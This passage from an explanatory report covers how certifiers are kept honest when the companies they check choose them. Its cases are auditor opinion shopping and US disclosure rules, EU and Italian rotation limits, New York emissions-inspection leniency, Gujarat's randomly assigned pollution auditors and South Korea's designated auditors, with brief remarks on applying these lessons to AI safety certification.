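They also found no shopping for going-concern opinions after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditors following the collapse of Enron. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* reports the opposite result from a study of more than 11,000 distressed companies between 2004 and 2012. The two results could both be right, because fewer than 1% of the companies in the Newton sample received a going-concern opinion, so few of them had any reason to shop to avoid one, while distressed companies often have such a reason.

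These results raise doubts about plans that rely on competition between private certifiers, such as Hadfield and Clark's. They don't justify a monopoly, though, since Ho (2019), in *Competition in the Market for Assurance Services*, found that audit quality was highest at an intermediate level of competition.

### What an American company must announce

A listed American company that changes auditor must report the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's securities regulator, within four business days. It files the report under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the public notice companies use to disclose important events. It can't wait for its annual report, even if that report is due within days, according to the law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*.

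According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, the company must state in its notice whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed. Cooley warns companies against vaguer phrases such as "parted ways". The company must also disclose whether the board or one of its committees approved the decision, and whether the auditor had given an adverse or modified opinion in the past two years.

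The company must also describe any dispute with the auditor, from the last two audited years or since, that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the dispute hadn't been resolved to its satisfaction. This includes settled disputes, so a company can't keep a dispute out of the notice by giving way on the accounts and then dismissing the auditor for raising it.

The company then has to show its account to the former auditor and ask it to write a letter to the SEC saying whether it agrees. The company files this letter publicly with the notice. If the auditor refuses to write one, under SEC guidance the company should disclose the refusal. If the company does not report the change on time, the former auditor must notify the SEC itself.

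Sometimes a company announces that its auditor will leave but lets the auditor finish the year's work first. According to Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), the company must then file an amended notice within four business days of the auditor's actual departure. The amendment must cover any disagreements up to that date.

Suppose an auditor tells a company in October that $40 million of its inventory looks unsellable, and the company dismisses the auditor on Monday 2 November. The company must file a notice describing the dispute by Friday 6 November. If the auditor had only begun to ask questions, the company could argue that they had not yet disagreed. To cover that case, the company must also report any warning that the auditor needed to widen its audit, or to investigate something that might change the accounts, if the dismissal prevented that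 work. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such rule for a verifier that loses its contract during an investigation.

The disclosure requirement has a large gap, because the company must say that it dismissed its auditor but doesn't have to say why if there was no disagreement or other reportable problem.

### What investors learn from the notice

Most companies take advantage of that omission. In Lennox's American study, companies gave a reason for only 163 of the 828 dismissals, about 20%. The most common reason, given by 55 companies, was a wish for lower fees. Companies rarely disclose a disagreement with their auditor, but Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols in which share prices fell when companies announced a change of auditor that involved one.

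Burks and Stevens (2021) examined some 1,400 auditor dismissals to see whether companies' disclosures about them predicted restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The disagreements and other concerns that companies disclosed did not systematically predict restatements, according to Notre Dame's *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*.

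Part of the reason may be that neither side wants a public argument. The company writes the notice and has a strong incentive to describe the parting as friendly. The auditor can contradict the notice in its letter, but embarrassing a former client may make it harder to win new ones. If the two sides avoided a formal disagreement, the auditor can truthfully confirm in the letter that there was none.

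Burks and Stevens found a better warning sign in the date of the dismissal, which a company can't easily hide even though it can choose how to word the announcement. Companies that dismissed their auditor after the second quarter later had markedly more restatements, material weaknesses and removals from stock exchanges than those that did so soon after filing their annual report, according to the trade publication CFO, which covered an earlier draft of the paper. This agrees with what Lennox and Newton and colleagues found by a different method.

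A change of auditor is also informative in itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors, studied companies that had to reissue their accounts because of a major error. From 2005 to 2024, an average of 29% of them had changed auditor in the year before the restatement, according to the PCAOB's *Data Points*. Among companies in general, an average of 11% changed auditor each year.

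Even so, most changes are harmless. If 2% of companies were to have a major restatement next year, the PCAOB's figures would imply a risk of about 5% for a company that has just changed auditor (0.29 × 2% ÷ 0.11), and the other 95% would be false alarms. The figures also have two opposite explanations. Some companies may have changed auditor to hide a problem that later came out. In other cases, the new auditor may have found an error that the old one missed, as supporters of rotation hope.

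The notice might also discourage companies from shopping, by making a dismissal more embarrassing. Lennox expected American disclosure rules to make shopping rarer than in Britain, where companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange of a change of auditor. But he found that companies shopped successfully in both countries. Disclosure evidently didn't stop shopping, though we can't tell from the two studies how much more there would have been without the notice.

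A less visible rule may do more to pass on the old auditor's concerns. American auditing standards require a new auditor to speak to the old one before accepting the client, if the client permits it. The new auditor must ask about disagreements, management's honesty and why the old auditor thinks the change happened. A client's refusal to give permission is itself a warning but, as with the Erika, a warning helps only if the new certifier acts on it.

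### Nine years in Italy, ten or more in the EU

Italy has limited how long an audit firm can serve a listed company since 1975. Under the original rule, a company hired its auditor for three years and could renew the contract twice, so the firm had to leave after nine. Italy later replaced the three contracts with a single nine-year term, so the auditor no longer had to win its client's approval in the third and sixth years.

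The dairy company Parmalat showed how a client could get around the rule. It had to replace Grant Thornton as its main auditor in 1999 and chose Deloitte, but Grant Thornton went on auditing some of Parmalat's subsidiaries. One of them was Bonlat, a Cayman Islands company where Parmalat hid much of its fraud. Bonlat claimed to have almost €4 billion in a bank account that did not exist. The fraud came to light in December 2003, after Deloitte had been the main auditor for more than four years.

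Regulation 537/2014 has required listed companies, banks and insurers across the EU to rotate audit firms since June 2016. A firm can normally audit the same client for up to ten years. The firm and the other members of its network in the EU must then stay away from that client's audit for four years, so it can't hand the work to a sister firm. Individual partners must leave the audit after seven years.

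Countries can extend or shorten the ten-year limit. A country can let a company keep the same firm for up to 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender after the first ten, or up to 24 years if it appoints a second firm to audit jointly with the first. In exceptional cases, a regulator can add two more years. Italy has kept its shorter, nine-year limit.

In a tender, unlike rotation, the existing auditor can win the contract again. An auditor that hopes for another ten years therefore has a lot of future income to protect in year nine, when rotation was supposed to make it independent. In a joint audit, a company that wants a lenient opinion has to persuade two firms.

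EU law also lets a company dismiss its auditor before the tenure limit only on proper grounds, and a difference of opinion about accounting or audit procedures doesn't count. A company can still pressure its auditor by promising or withholding other work, or at renewal if the contract is short. But when combined with a long fixed term, the ban on such dismissals reduces *p*, the chance of losing the client over a refusal, while the tenure limit reduces *V*, the value of keeping the client.

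### Why America rotates partners

The United States limits how long individuals can work on a company's audit, but not how long the firm can. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must leave after five years. Their replacements have no friendship with the client's finance director and no earlier judgements to defend. But the firm still wants to keep the client, so it has almost as much financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

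Partner rotation gives a company less opportunity to shop. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) applied Lennox's method to many years of Spanish data. They found that companies shopped successfully by switching audit firms, but found no sign that they did so by switching partners within a firm. An earlier study of China had found shopping between partners, so whether companies can shop this way may depend on how much say they have over which partner they get.

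In August 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on whether to make companies rotate audit firms as well. According to its consultation paper, auditors at the 500 largest American companies had an average tenure of about 21 years. The PCAOB had found audits in which the auditor seemed too willing to accept management's word, and it wondered whether a firm that expects to keep a client for decades can be sceptical. It also admitted that it had found no link between long tenure and poor work in a preliminary look at its own inspections.

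Companies and accounting firms overwhelmingly opposed mandatory rotation, objecting to the cost and to losing an auditor that knew the business. Some also warned that rotation would increase shopping, because firms competing for newly available clients might offer them favourable treatment. Newton and colleagues quote a former chief executive of Deloitte, who told the regulator that rotation would let companies disguise shopping by presenting a voluntary change "as obligatory". In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid a rotation rule, and the PCAOB dropped the project that year.

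The Deloitte argument holds for changes made when the limit is reached, since everyone expects those, but not for earlier ones. Under a ten-year limit, a company that changes auditor in year six can't claim that the law forced it to. Investors could even find early changes easier to spot, because companies planning an ordinary change might wait for the deadline.

### What happened after forced changes

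Much of the American debate relied on forecasts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had ordered a study of rotation from the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which published *Public Accounting Firms* in 2003. About 79% of the large accounting firms and big companies it surveyed thought that changing auditors raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years. The agency estimated that a forced change could add 43% to 128% of a normal year's audit cost in the first year, or 4% to 13% a year when spread over a ten-year term. These estimates rested partly on answers from firms and companies that opposed the rule.

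Italy offers evidence from actual rotations. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, compared fees and hours worked before and after forced changes. They found:

| Period | Fees compared with normal | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Old auditor's last year | 7% higher | No drop in effort or quality |
| New auditor's first year | 16% lower | 17% more hours of work |
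| Following years | Higher, by more than the first-year discount | Lower-quality earnings figures in the first three years than later |

In its first year, the new auditor worked 17% more hours for a 16% lower fee. If both percentages refer to the same normal audit, it earned about 28% less per hour (0.84 ÷ 1.17 = 0.72). It made up the loss by charging more afterwards. An auditor in this position badly needs to keep the client, so rotation can make it more dependent on the company at the start of its term, when it also knows the company least.

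The early drop in quality may reflect ignorance rather than leniency, since a new auditor can miss an error because it doesn't yet know which warehouse always overstates its stock. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found a similar pattern in the United States, where fraud was more likely during an auditor's first three years and no more likely after a long tenure. But the American companies had chosen when to change auditor, and a company planning a fraud might well want a new one. The Italian result is more useful for judging rotation because Italian law determined when the old firm had to leave.

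Another Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), covered the years when companies hired auditors on three-year contracts. It found that auditors were stricter in the third and last contract than in the first two. The model of the certifier's choice would predict this, because an auditor in its final contract has no renewal to lose. But by then the auditor had also had six years to learn about the company, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

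### Fresh eyes, lost knowledge and another choice

The two Italian studies suggest a problem with rotation, which is that the benefit comes late. An auditor works best when it knows the client well and has no hope of being hired again, and under a nine-year limit both are true only near the end. A shorter limit would bring that period sooner, but companies would also have new auditors more often. The share of time a company spends with an auditor who is in the first three years of the job would rise from a third under a nine-year limit to half under a six-year limit.

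An auditor might do better work throughout its term if it expects a successor to go through its files. This effect is hard to measure by comparing early and late years under the same rule, because the auditor expects a successor in all of them. The Italian studies could therefore miss some of the benefit of rotation. However, the Big Four audit most large companies, so a firm may be reluctant to expose a rival's mistakes when that rival could later take over one of its own clients.

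Rotation also gives companies more chances to shop. A company that keeps its auditor for 21 years chooses one roughly twice in four decades, while a company with a ten-year limit chooses four times. At each change, the company can meet several firms, learn how each would treat a doubtful item and pick the most agreeable. The EU tries to limit this by requiring the audit committee to recommend at least two candidates and state which it prefers. Lennox's findings on dismissals suggest that such committees can recognise a bad reason for changing auditor, but that managers sometimes get their way anyway.

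Lennox's and Newton's results suggest that the danger is greatest when a company already knows what its auditor is about to say. A forced change on a date fixed nine years earlier gives a company little chance to escape a particular finding, unless the finding arrives in the last year. But as long as companies choose their own auditors, no limit on tenure will stop them from picking a firm with a reputation for leniency. In South Korea, a public body designates the auditor for some companies.

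## Emissions inspectors in New York and Gujarat

Researchers who study company auditors have to estimate what opinion an honest auditor would have given. Pollution tests are easier to study because inspectors do many of them and someone else can often repeat the measurement. Researchers have examined how garages in New York State behave when drivers choose who tests their cars. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists took a similar choice away from factories and measured what changed.

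### Why a garage would pass a dirty car

New York licenses private repair shops, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. The state sets the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages earn little from testing. They earn much more from repairs. Servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost its owner over $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of that as gross profit. An owner annoyed by a failed test may take their repair work to another garage.

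Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They found that owners whose car had failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. The records identify cars but not owners, so some of these owners may have sold a troublesome car instead of switching stations. But stations with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which is hard to explain by car sales alone.

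A failed test can also bring a garage immediate repair work, which gives it a reason to be strict. Bennett and colleagues think this incentive is weaker, because the driver can have the car retested at another station. The state also grants a one-year waiver to a car that still fails after $450 of repairs, which limits how much work a garage can expect.

The business, more than the individual inspector, seems to decide how lenient to be. Garages pay inspectors by the hour, undercover investigators have rarely found bribes, and inspectors who change jobs tend to adopt their new employer's pass rate.

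### Pass rates and the garage next door

To see whether competition makes stations more lenient, Bennett and colleagues counted how many other stations lay within 0.2 miles of each one, or about two city blocks. The average was 1.6. They then estimated a model that, in simplified form, is:

*P* = *a* × *N* + *b* × *X* + *e*

*P* is 1 if the car passed and 0 if it failed. *N* is the number of nearby stations, *X* is the car's mileage, age, make and model, plus the neighbourhood and year, and *e* is everything else. The estimate for *a* was 0.00089, so each extra rival raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

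Stations with many others nearby might pass more cars without being more lenient, because their customers look after their cars better or their mechanics learn useful techniques from neighbouring stations. Bennett and colleagues checked this with 442 stations belonging to city governments, universities and utilities, which test only their own vehicles and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of nearby stations and, if anything, fell.

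The strongest evidence comes from a difference in how the test treats older and newer cars. The inspector plugs a device into the car's computer, which stores fault codes. A mechanic can erase the codes, but the computer must then repeat its self-checks while the car is driven, and a car with too many unfinished checks fails. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 may have two unfinished checks, while later cars may have only one, so hiding a fault is easier in the older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Cheating by erasing codes would explain this difference, whereas better maintenance or friendlier service would probably have affected the newer cars too.

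Competition had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations were slightly stricter than established ones when they had no rivals nearby, but their pass rates rose about four times as much with each additional rival. They needed customers and couldn't offer discounts because the price was fixed. New certifiers would probably face the same temptation to be lenient in a licensing scheme that relies on them entering the market.

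Bennett and colleagues caution that their results can't prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open. Station owners might prefer areas where drivers already expect an easy pass, but that would not explain why the pattern almost disappears for cars that are harder to pass by cheating.

The researchers estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is equal to only about 2% of the failures that did occur. The estimate leaves out the influence of rivals half a mile away and any cheating unrelated to competition, so it doesn't measure total leniency. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently.

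In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of its inspection stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The state also set the inspection fee, but customers could still choose the most lenient garage. Bennett and colleagues suggest the fixed fee may have made leniency more tempting because garages couldn't compete on price.

### How Gujarat's factories chose their auditors

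In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered polluting factories to undergo outside audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a research funder that supported the later experiment. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

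The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on no more than 15 factories a year and had to renew its certification every two years. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports and cut off water and electricity to factories that filed no audit. An audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, compared with nine for company auditors in Italy.

But the prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Among factories that disclosed what they paid, the average was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At such prices, some auditors were probably filling in readings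 they had never taken. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The three-year limit evidently did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Rotation made the current client less valuable to an auditor, but one known for leniency could still hope to win the next client. Nobody tested whether the audits would have been even worse without the limit, but the results are a reason not to rely on rotation alone where certifiers have many possible clients.

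### Random auditors, a central fund and surprise checks

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, using 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund raised for the study. The fee was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit, and neither the factory nor the auditor could negotiate it.

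Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that these visits might happen but not where. The colleges held a different class of licence and could not audit these factories, so they could not win clients by going easy on an auditor or embarrassing one.

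In the first year, auditors received the same fee however accurate they were. In the second, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, scoring each reading as

*d* = (*A* − *B*) / *s*

where *A* is the auditor's reading, *B* is the back-check and *s* is the standard deviation of back-check readings for that pollutant, a measure of how widely they vary. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 200 and *s* was 80, the score would be −0.75. The researchers averaged the scores for water and for air, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000, so the second year tested how the money was divided rather than a general pay rise.

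At the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator. These visits let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent inspectors' findings in both groups.

### What the auditors reported and what the factories did

The clearest sign that auditors invented readings was how many fell just below the legal limit. The limit for soot and dust particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-checks were. Auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while 59% were over it in back-checks. An auditor who wanted to protect a client had good reason to choose a figure slightly below the limit, because a very low one might have looked suspicious.

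Under the new system, the share of particle readings just below the limit fell to 39%. That was still well above the 14% that back-checks found there, so some auditors were probably still shading their figures. Across all the pollutants studied, the results were roughly these:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
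| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Part of the gap under the old system could have arisen without false reporting, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But factories that cleaned up for a visit would have produced a wide range of low readings, not a cluster just under the limit. They could also have cleaned up for visits under the new system, where the gap was much smaller.

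Better auditors do not explain the improvement either. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, with the same staff and equipment but different incentives. In a within-firm comparison covering both years, firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at factories from both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference.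 When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish severe violations. It issued a closure notice or an order to cut off power over 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so accurate certification mainly changed the behaviour of factories that the regulator was likely to punish.

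Factories could also avoid an honest report by not filing one. About 30% of factories in each group submitted no audit in a typical year. Some had closed or were not covered by the rule, but others chose to risk a penalty. The new system did not clearly raise the filing rate. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories were among those that did not file under the old system. Assigning certifiers therefore does little good if clients can skip the assessment.

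### Which part of the package did the work

The experiment can't show how much each remedy contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. In terms of the earlier model, the package reduced the auditor's fear of losing the client, raised the chance of exposure and, in the second year, penalized inaccuracy. Testing every combination of the four parts would have left only about 30 factories in each group, too few for reliable results.

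There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution was already higher under it in the first year, before pay depended on accuracy, so random assignment, the fixed fee and back-checks together had some effect. When accuracy pay began, reported readings jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the new system but not in the old one. This suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers introduced it everywhere in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have contributed.

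The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had a reading back-checked recently became more accurate at factories under the old system, where they had not expected checks before. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative.

There is no separate evidence for random assignment. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor with too small a fee would still skip the measurements, while one with a generous fee and no supervision could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Without a fixed fee, an assigned auditor could demand a high price for not filing a bad report. Back-checks alone would leave auditors competing for clients who value leniency. These arguments are plausible, but they come from economic reasoning rather than the experiment.

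The size of the improvement also depends on how bad the old system was. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man and complained that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors do better than ones the factories choose and pay. The study was more useful than that suggests, because it also showed that factories cut their pollution, and it gave the regulator evidence it could use to push through a reform. But the complaint is a good reason not to expect an 80% drop in false reports elsewhere, since auditors who already take real measurements have less room to improve.

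Pollution is also unusually easy to back-check. An inspector can return within days, sample the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with the auditor's. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single difference proves little, but differences that consistently favour the client are hard to excuse. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole reform, including cleaner equipment, cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

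Back-checks would be less useful for testing a certifier's judgement that an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, since honest certifiers can disagree about that. Other parts of an AI assessment, such as a model's score on a fixed test, are more like a smoke sample, and a regulator could have them repeated cheaply. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, as with company accounts. The same would apply to a certifier who has to understand how a developer trains its models.

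The experiment lasted only two years. The researchers acknowledge that over a longer period, back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors they were supposed to test. Factories might also find new ways to influence an assigned auditor.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted part of the package. In 2012 the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and back-checks by academic experts, but they needed the High Court's permission to change a scheme the court had created. The reform took effect in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither officials nor auditors decide who checks each factory. Factories pay a fixed price for the audit.

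According to 3ie, the regulator was no longer using back-checks as of 2019. Officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to measure again. A careful reader might notice too many figures just under the limit, but can't tell whether an auditor invented a plausible one. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. It does not list paying auditors for accuracy among the changes the regulator approved.

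The experiment left open whether random assignment and a fixed fee are enough without back-checks, and the version Gujarat kept could have helped to answer this. They might be enough if audits stayed accurate after 2015, but back-checks were probably essential if false readings returned. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how accurate audits were after 2015, so the experiment's success is not evidence that the present scheme works equally well.

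Later research in Gujarat relied less on visiting auditors. In Surat, 344 factories installed devices that send the regulator live readings of the particles in their smoke. Researchers then randomly assigned half of them to a market where they could buy and sell permits to pollute. According to J-PAL, factories in the market cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. Both groups had the monitors, so the cut came from the market rather than from better measurement. But such a market needs emissions data that buyers and sellers trust, and continuous monitors can supply it without an auditor whom the factory might pressure.

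Other Indian states were slow to copy the audit reform. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but changed nothing, and in 2019 their factories still certified their own compliance. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had a court-ordered audit system to build on.

Random assignment has since entered national law through the Environment Audit Rules, which India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules require registered auditors to be assigned to projects at random, but other clauses refer to audits that the company itself assigns, which could let some companies keep choosing their auditor. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They make a designated agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance, but Rules 1 to 15 do not require it to back-check the auditors' readings. If a government official's report contradicts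 the auditor's, the official's prevails, though this helps only when an official has inspected the same site. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Results may take time, since India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* (2026) was still advising businesses in December 2026 on how to prepare.

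## Auditors and rating agencies chosen by a public body

South Korea takes the choice of auditor away from listed companies for three years in every nine. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress told the SEC to study a board that would choose rating agencies for bond issuers. The SEC did the study but never created the board.

### Six years of choice and three without

Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* traces the South Korean rule to an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, which led to a revised External Audit Act in November 2018. Under the rule, a listed company can choose its own auditor for six years, then the financial authorities designate one for the next three. The first companies to enter the three-year period had designated auditors from 2020 to 2022 and could choose again in 2023.

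In the earlier model of the certifier's choice, designation nearly eliminates *p*, the chance that an auditor will lose its client because of a refusal. An auditor that objects to the accounts in its first designated year will still keep the client for the second and third. The rule may also make auditors more careful in the six years before designation, because the client won't choose their successor.

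According to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities to Establish Coordination Body for Auditor 'Opinion Discrepancies'*, regulators planned a body to handle disputes between outgoing and incoming auditors, which they expected to become much more common as designated auditors corrected earlier accounts. A designated auditor has little reason to protect its predecessor's work, but it may also be too quick to call a debatable judgement an error, since another firm will take the blame.

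The authorities can also designate an auditor outside the nine-year cycle, for example when a company's finances deteriorate or it faces enforcement action. Asia Business Daily (2026) reports that 1,971 companies had designated auditors in 2025, up from 1,667 two years earlier. Designations for a specific reason rose, while those under the cycle fell. Designating auditors for a specific reason targets the companies most tempted to shop for a lenient one, because a company in financial trouble has the most to lose from an honest opinion.

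### Matching companies with audit firms

Regulators match audit firms to companies mainly by size. They sort companies by assets and audit firms by size and quality, and have reserved the largest companies for the largest firms. This protects a big company from an auditor too small for the job, but it leaves few candidates. If four firms qualify to audit a bank and two of them already sell it consulting services that would compromise their independence, the regulator has only two to choose from. In principle, the bank could rule out a firm it feared by hiring that firm as a consultant.

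In July 2026 the regulators proposed that mid-sized accounting firms with high audit quality be allowed to audit large listed companies, according to Asia Business Daily. The proposal would also require the biggest firms to set up oversight bodies with outside members.

A company can ask for a different auditor on limited grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a need to share an auditor with its parent company, but not because it expects a strict audit. Requests for a different auditor fell by 55% in a round covering 1,469 companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies*. Companies may have been happier with their auditors, or may have learned which requests would fail.

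Some matches have been awkward. Asia Business Daily's *80% of Listed Companies Say "External Audits Increase Time and Costs, Causing Burden"* mentions a company in the south-eastern province of Gyeongnam that was assigned an auditor from Seoul. Jeong Do-jin, a professor at Chung-Ang University, complained that the system "mechanically assigns auditors" and that companies doubted whether the auditors were capable.

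### Longer audits at a higher price

Audit fees rose by 84.1% over four years and the cost per hour by 30.2%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. This implies that audits took about 41% more hours (1.841 ÷ 1.302 = 1.41), so more than half of the increase paid for extra work and the rest for higher hourly rates.

Companies argue that designated auditors overcharged clients who couldn't go elsewhere, and some companies' fees rose by more than 80% in the year they were assigned one. Hourly rates rose by 38.4% at the Big Four and by 23.5% at other firms, which fits the complaint because the Big Four have the fewest rivals for large clients. But the 2018 reforms also set standard hours for audits and required auditors to examine internal controls, and companies blamed those changes too, so designation can't explain the whole rise. Gujarat avoided overcharging by fixing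 the fee.

It is harder to tell whether the audits got better. Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* reports that a Korean Accounting Association study found quality tended to improve as hours and fees rose, but companies objected that a tendency doesn't show the reforms worked. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which oversees the audits, surveyed 156 companies that had just received designated auditors. They saw little improvement and complained of unreasonable demands for documents. Asia Business Daily also reports that foreign investment banks, South Korean pension funds and rating agencies told the FSS they viewed the system favourably. Companies pay for stricter audits and bear the inconvenience, while investors and lenders get most of the benefit, so we would expect these answers whether or not the audits had improved.

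Critics also argue that regulators could get the same benefits by making companies change auditor without choosing the new one. In *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, Kim and Yi (2009) examined an earlier South Korean system under which regulators designated auditors for companies they considered risky. They compared companies' discretionary accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can adjust to flatter profits. These were lower at companies whose new auditor was designated than at companies that changed auditor voluntarily, which suggests that the regulator's choice had an effect beyond the change itself. However, managers who knew that the regulator suspected them may have become more cautious whoever audited them.

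Fees later began to fall. In June 2026 the FSS called in the heads of audit from 12 accounting firms to warn them about quality, according to Asia Business Daily's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies*. The average fee for a listed company had dropped steadily from 265 million won (under $200,000), and audit hours were falling too, as firms competed for clients on price. Three years with a designated auditor evidently don't guarantee a thorough audit in the six years that follow. In a February 2026 plan, the regulators said they would prioritize inspecting companies whose audits took fewer hours.

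### From a fixed timetable towards risk

Companies have lobbied against the rule from the start. Researchers on a project for the regulators suggested letting companies choose their own auditors for nine years instead of six, or shortening the designated period. In June 2023 the regulators decided to keep both periods for the time being. Since May 2025, however, they have been able to postpone designation by three years for companies with outstanding accounting and audit governance, according to Asia Business Daily.

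An evaluation committee judges which companies deserve a deferral. Asia Business Daily reported that the criteria announced in October 2024 were an independent and expert audit committee, evidence that the audit committee works effectively, and good internal accounting. A company that gets a deferral chooses its auditor for nine years and then has a designated one for three, so it spends a quarter of its time with a designated auditor instead of a third. The regulators chose deferral over permanent exemption, which is sensible because a company with an excellent audit committee today may have a weak one in six years.

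The February 2026 plan would, however, extend designation to some unlisted companies. According to Asia Business Daily's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection*, it would cover those with at least 500 billion won in assets if their largest shareholder had changed three times in three years, or if they had suffered embezzlement or breach of trust. South Korea is gradually moving away from treating every listed company alike. This saves money, but regulators will have to identify risky companies before their accounts go wrong, whereas a fixed timetable also covers companies that nobody suspects.

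### Why a bond issuer would ask several agencies

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, usually given as a grade from AAA down to D. Many pension funds and life insurers have internal rules that restrict or forbid buying anything rated below BBB−, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Bond Rating Agencies* (2021), so a bond's rating can determine who is able to buy it. The issuer normally chooses the agency and pays for the rating.

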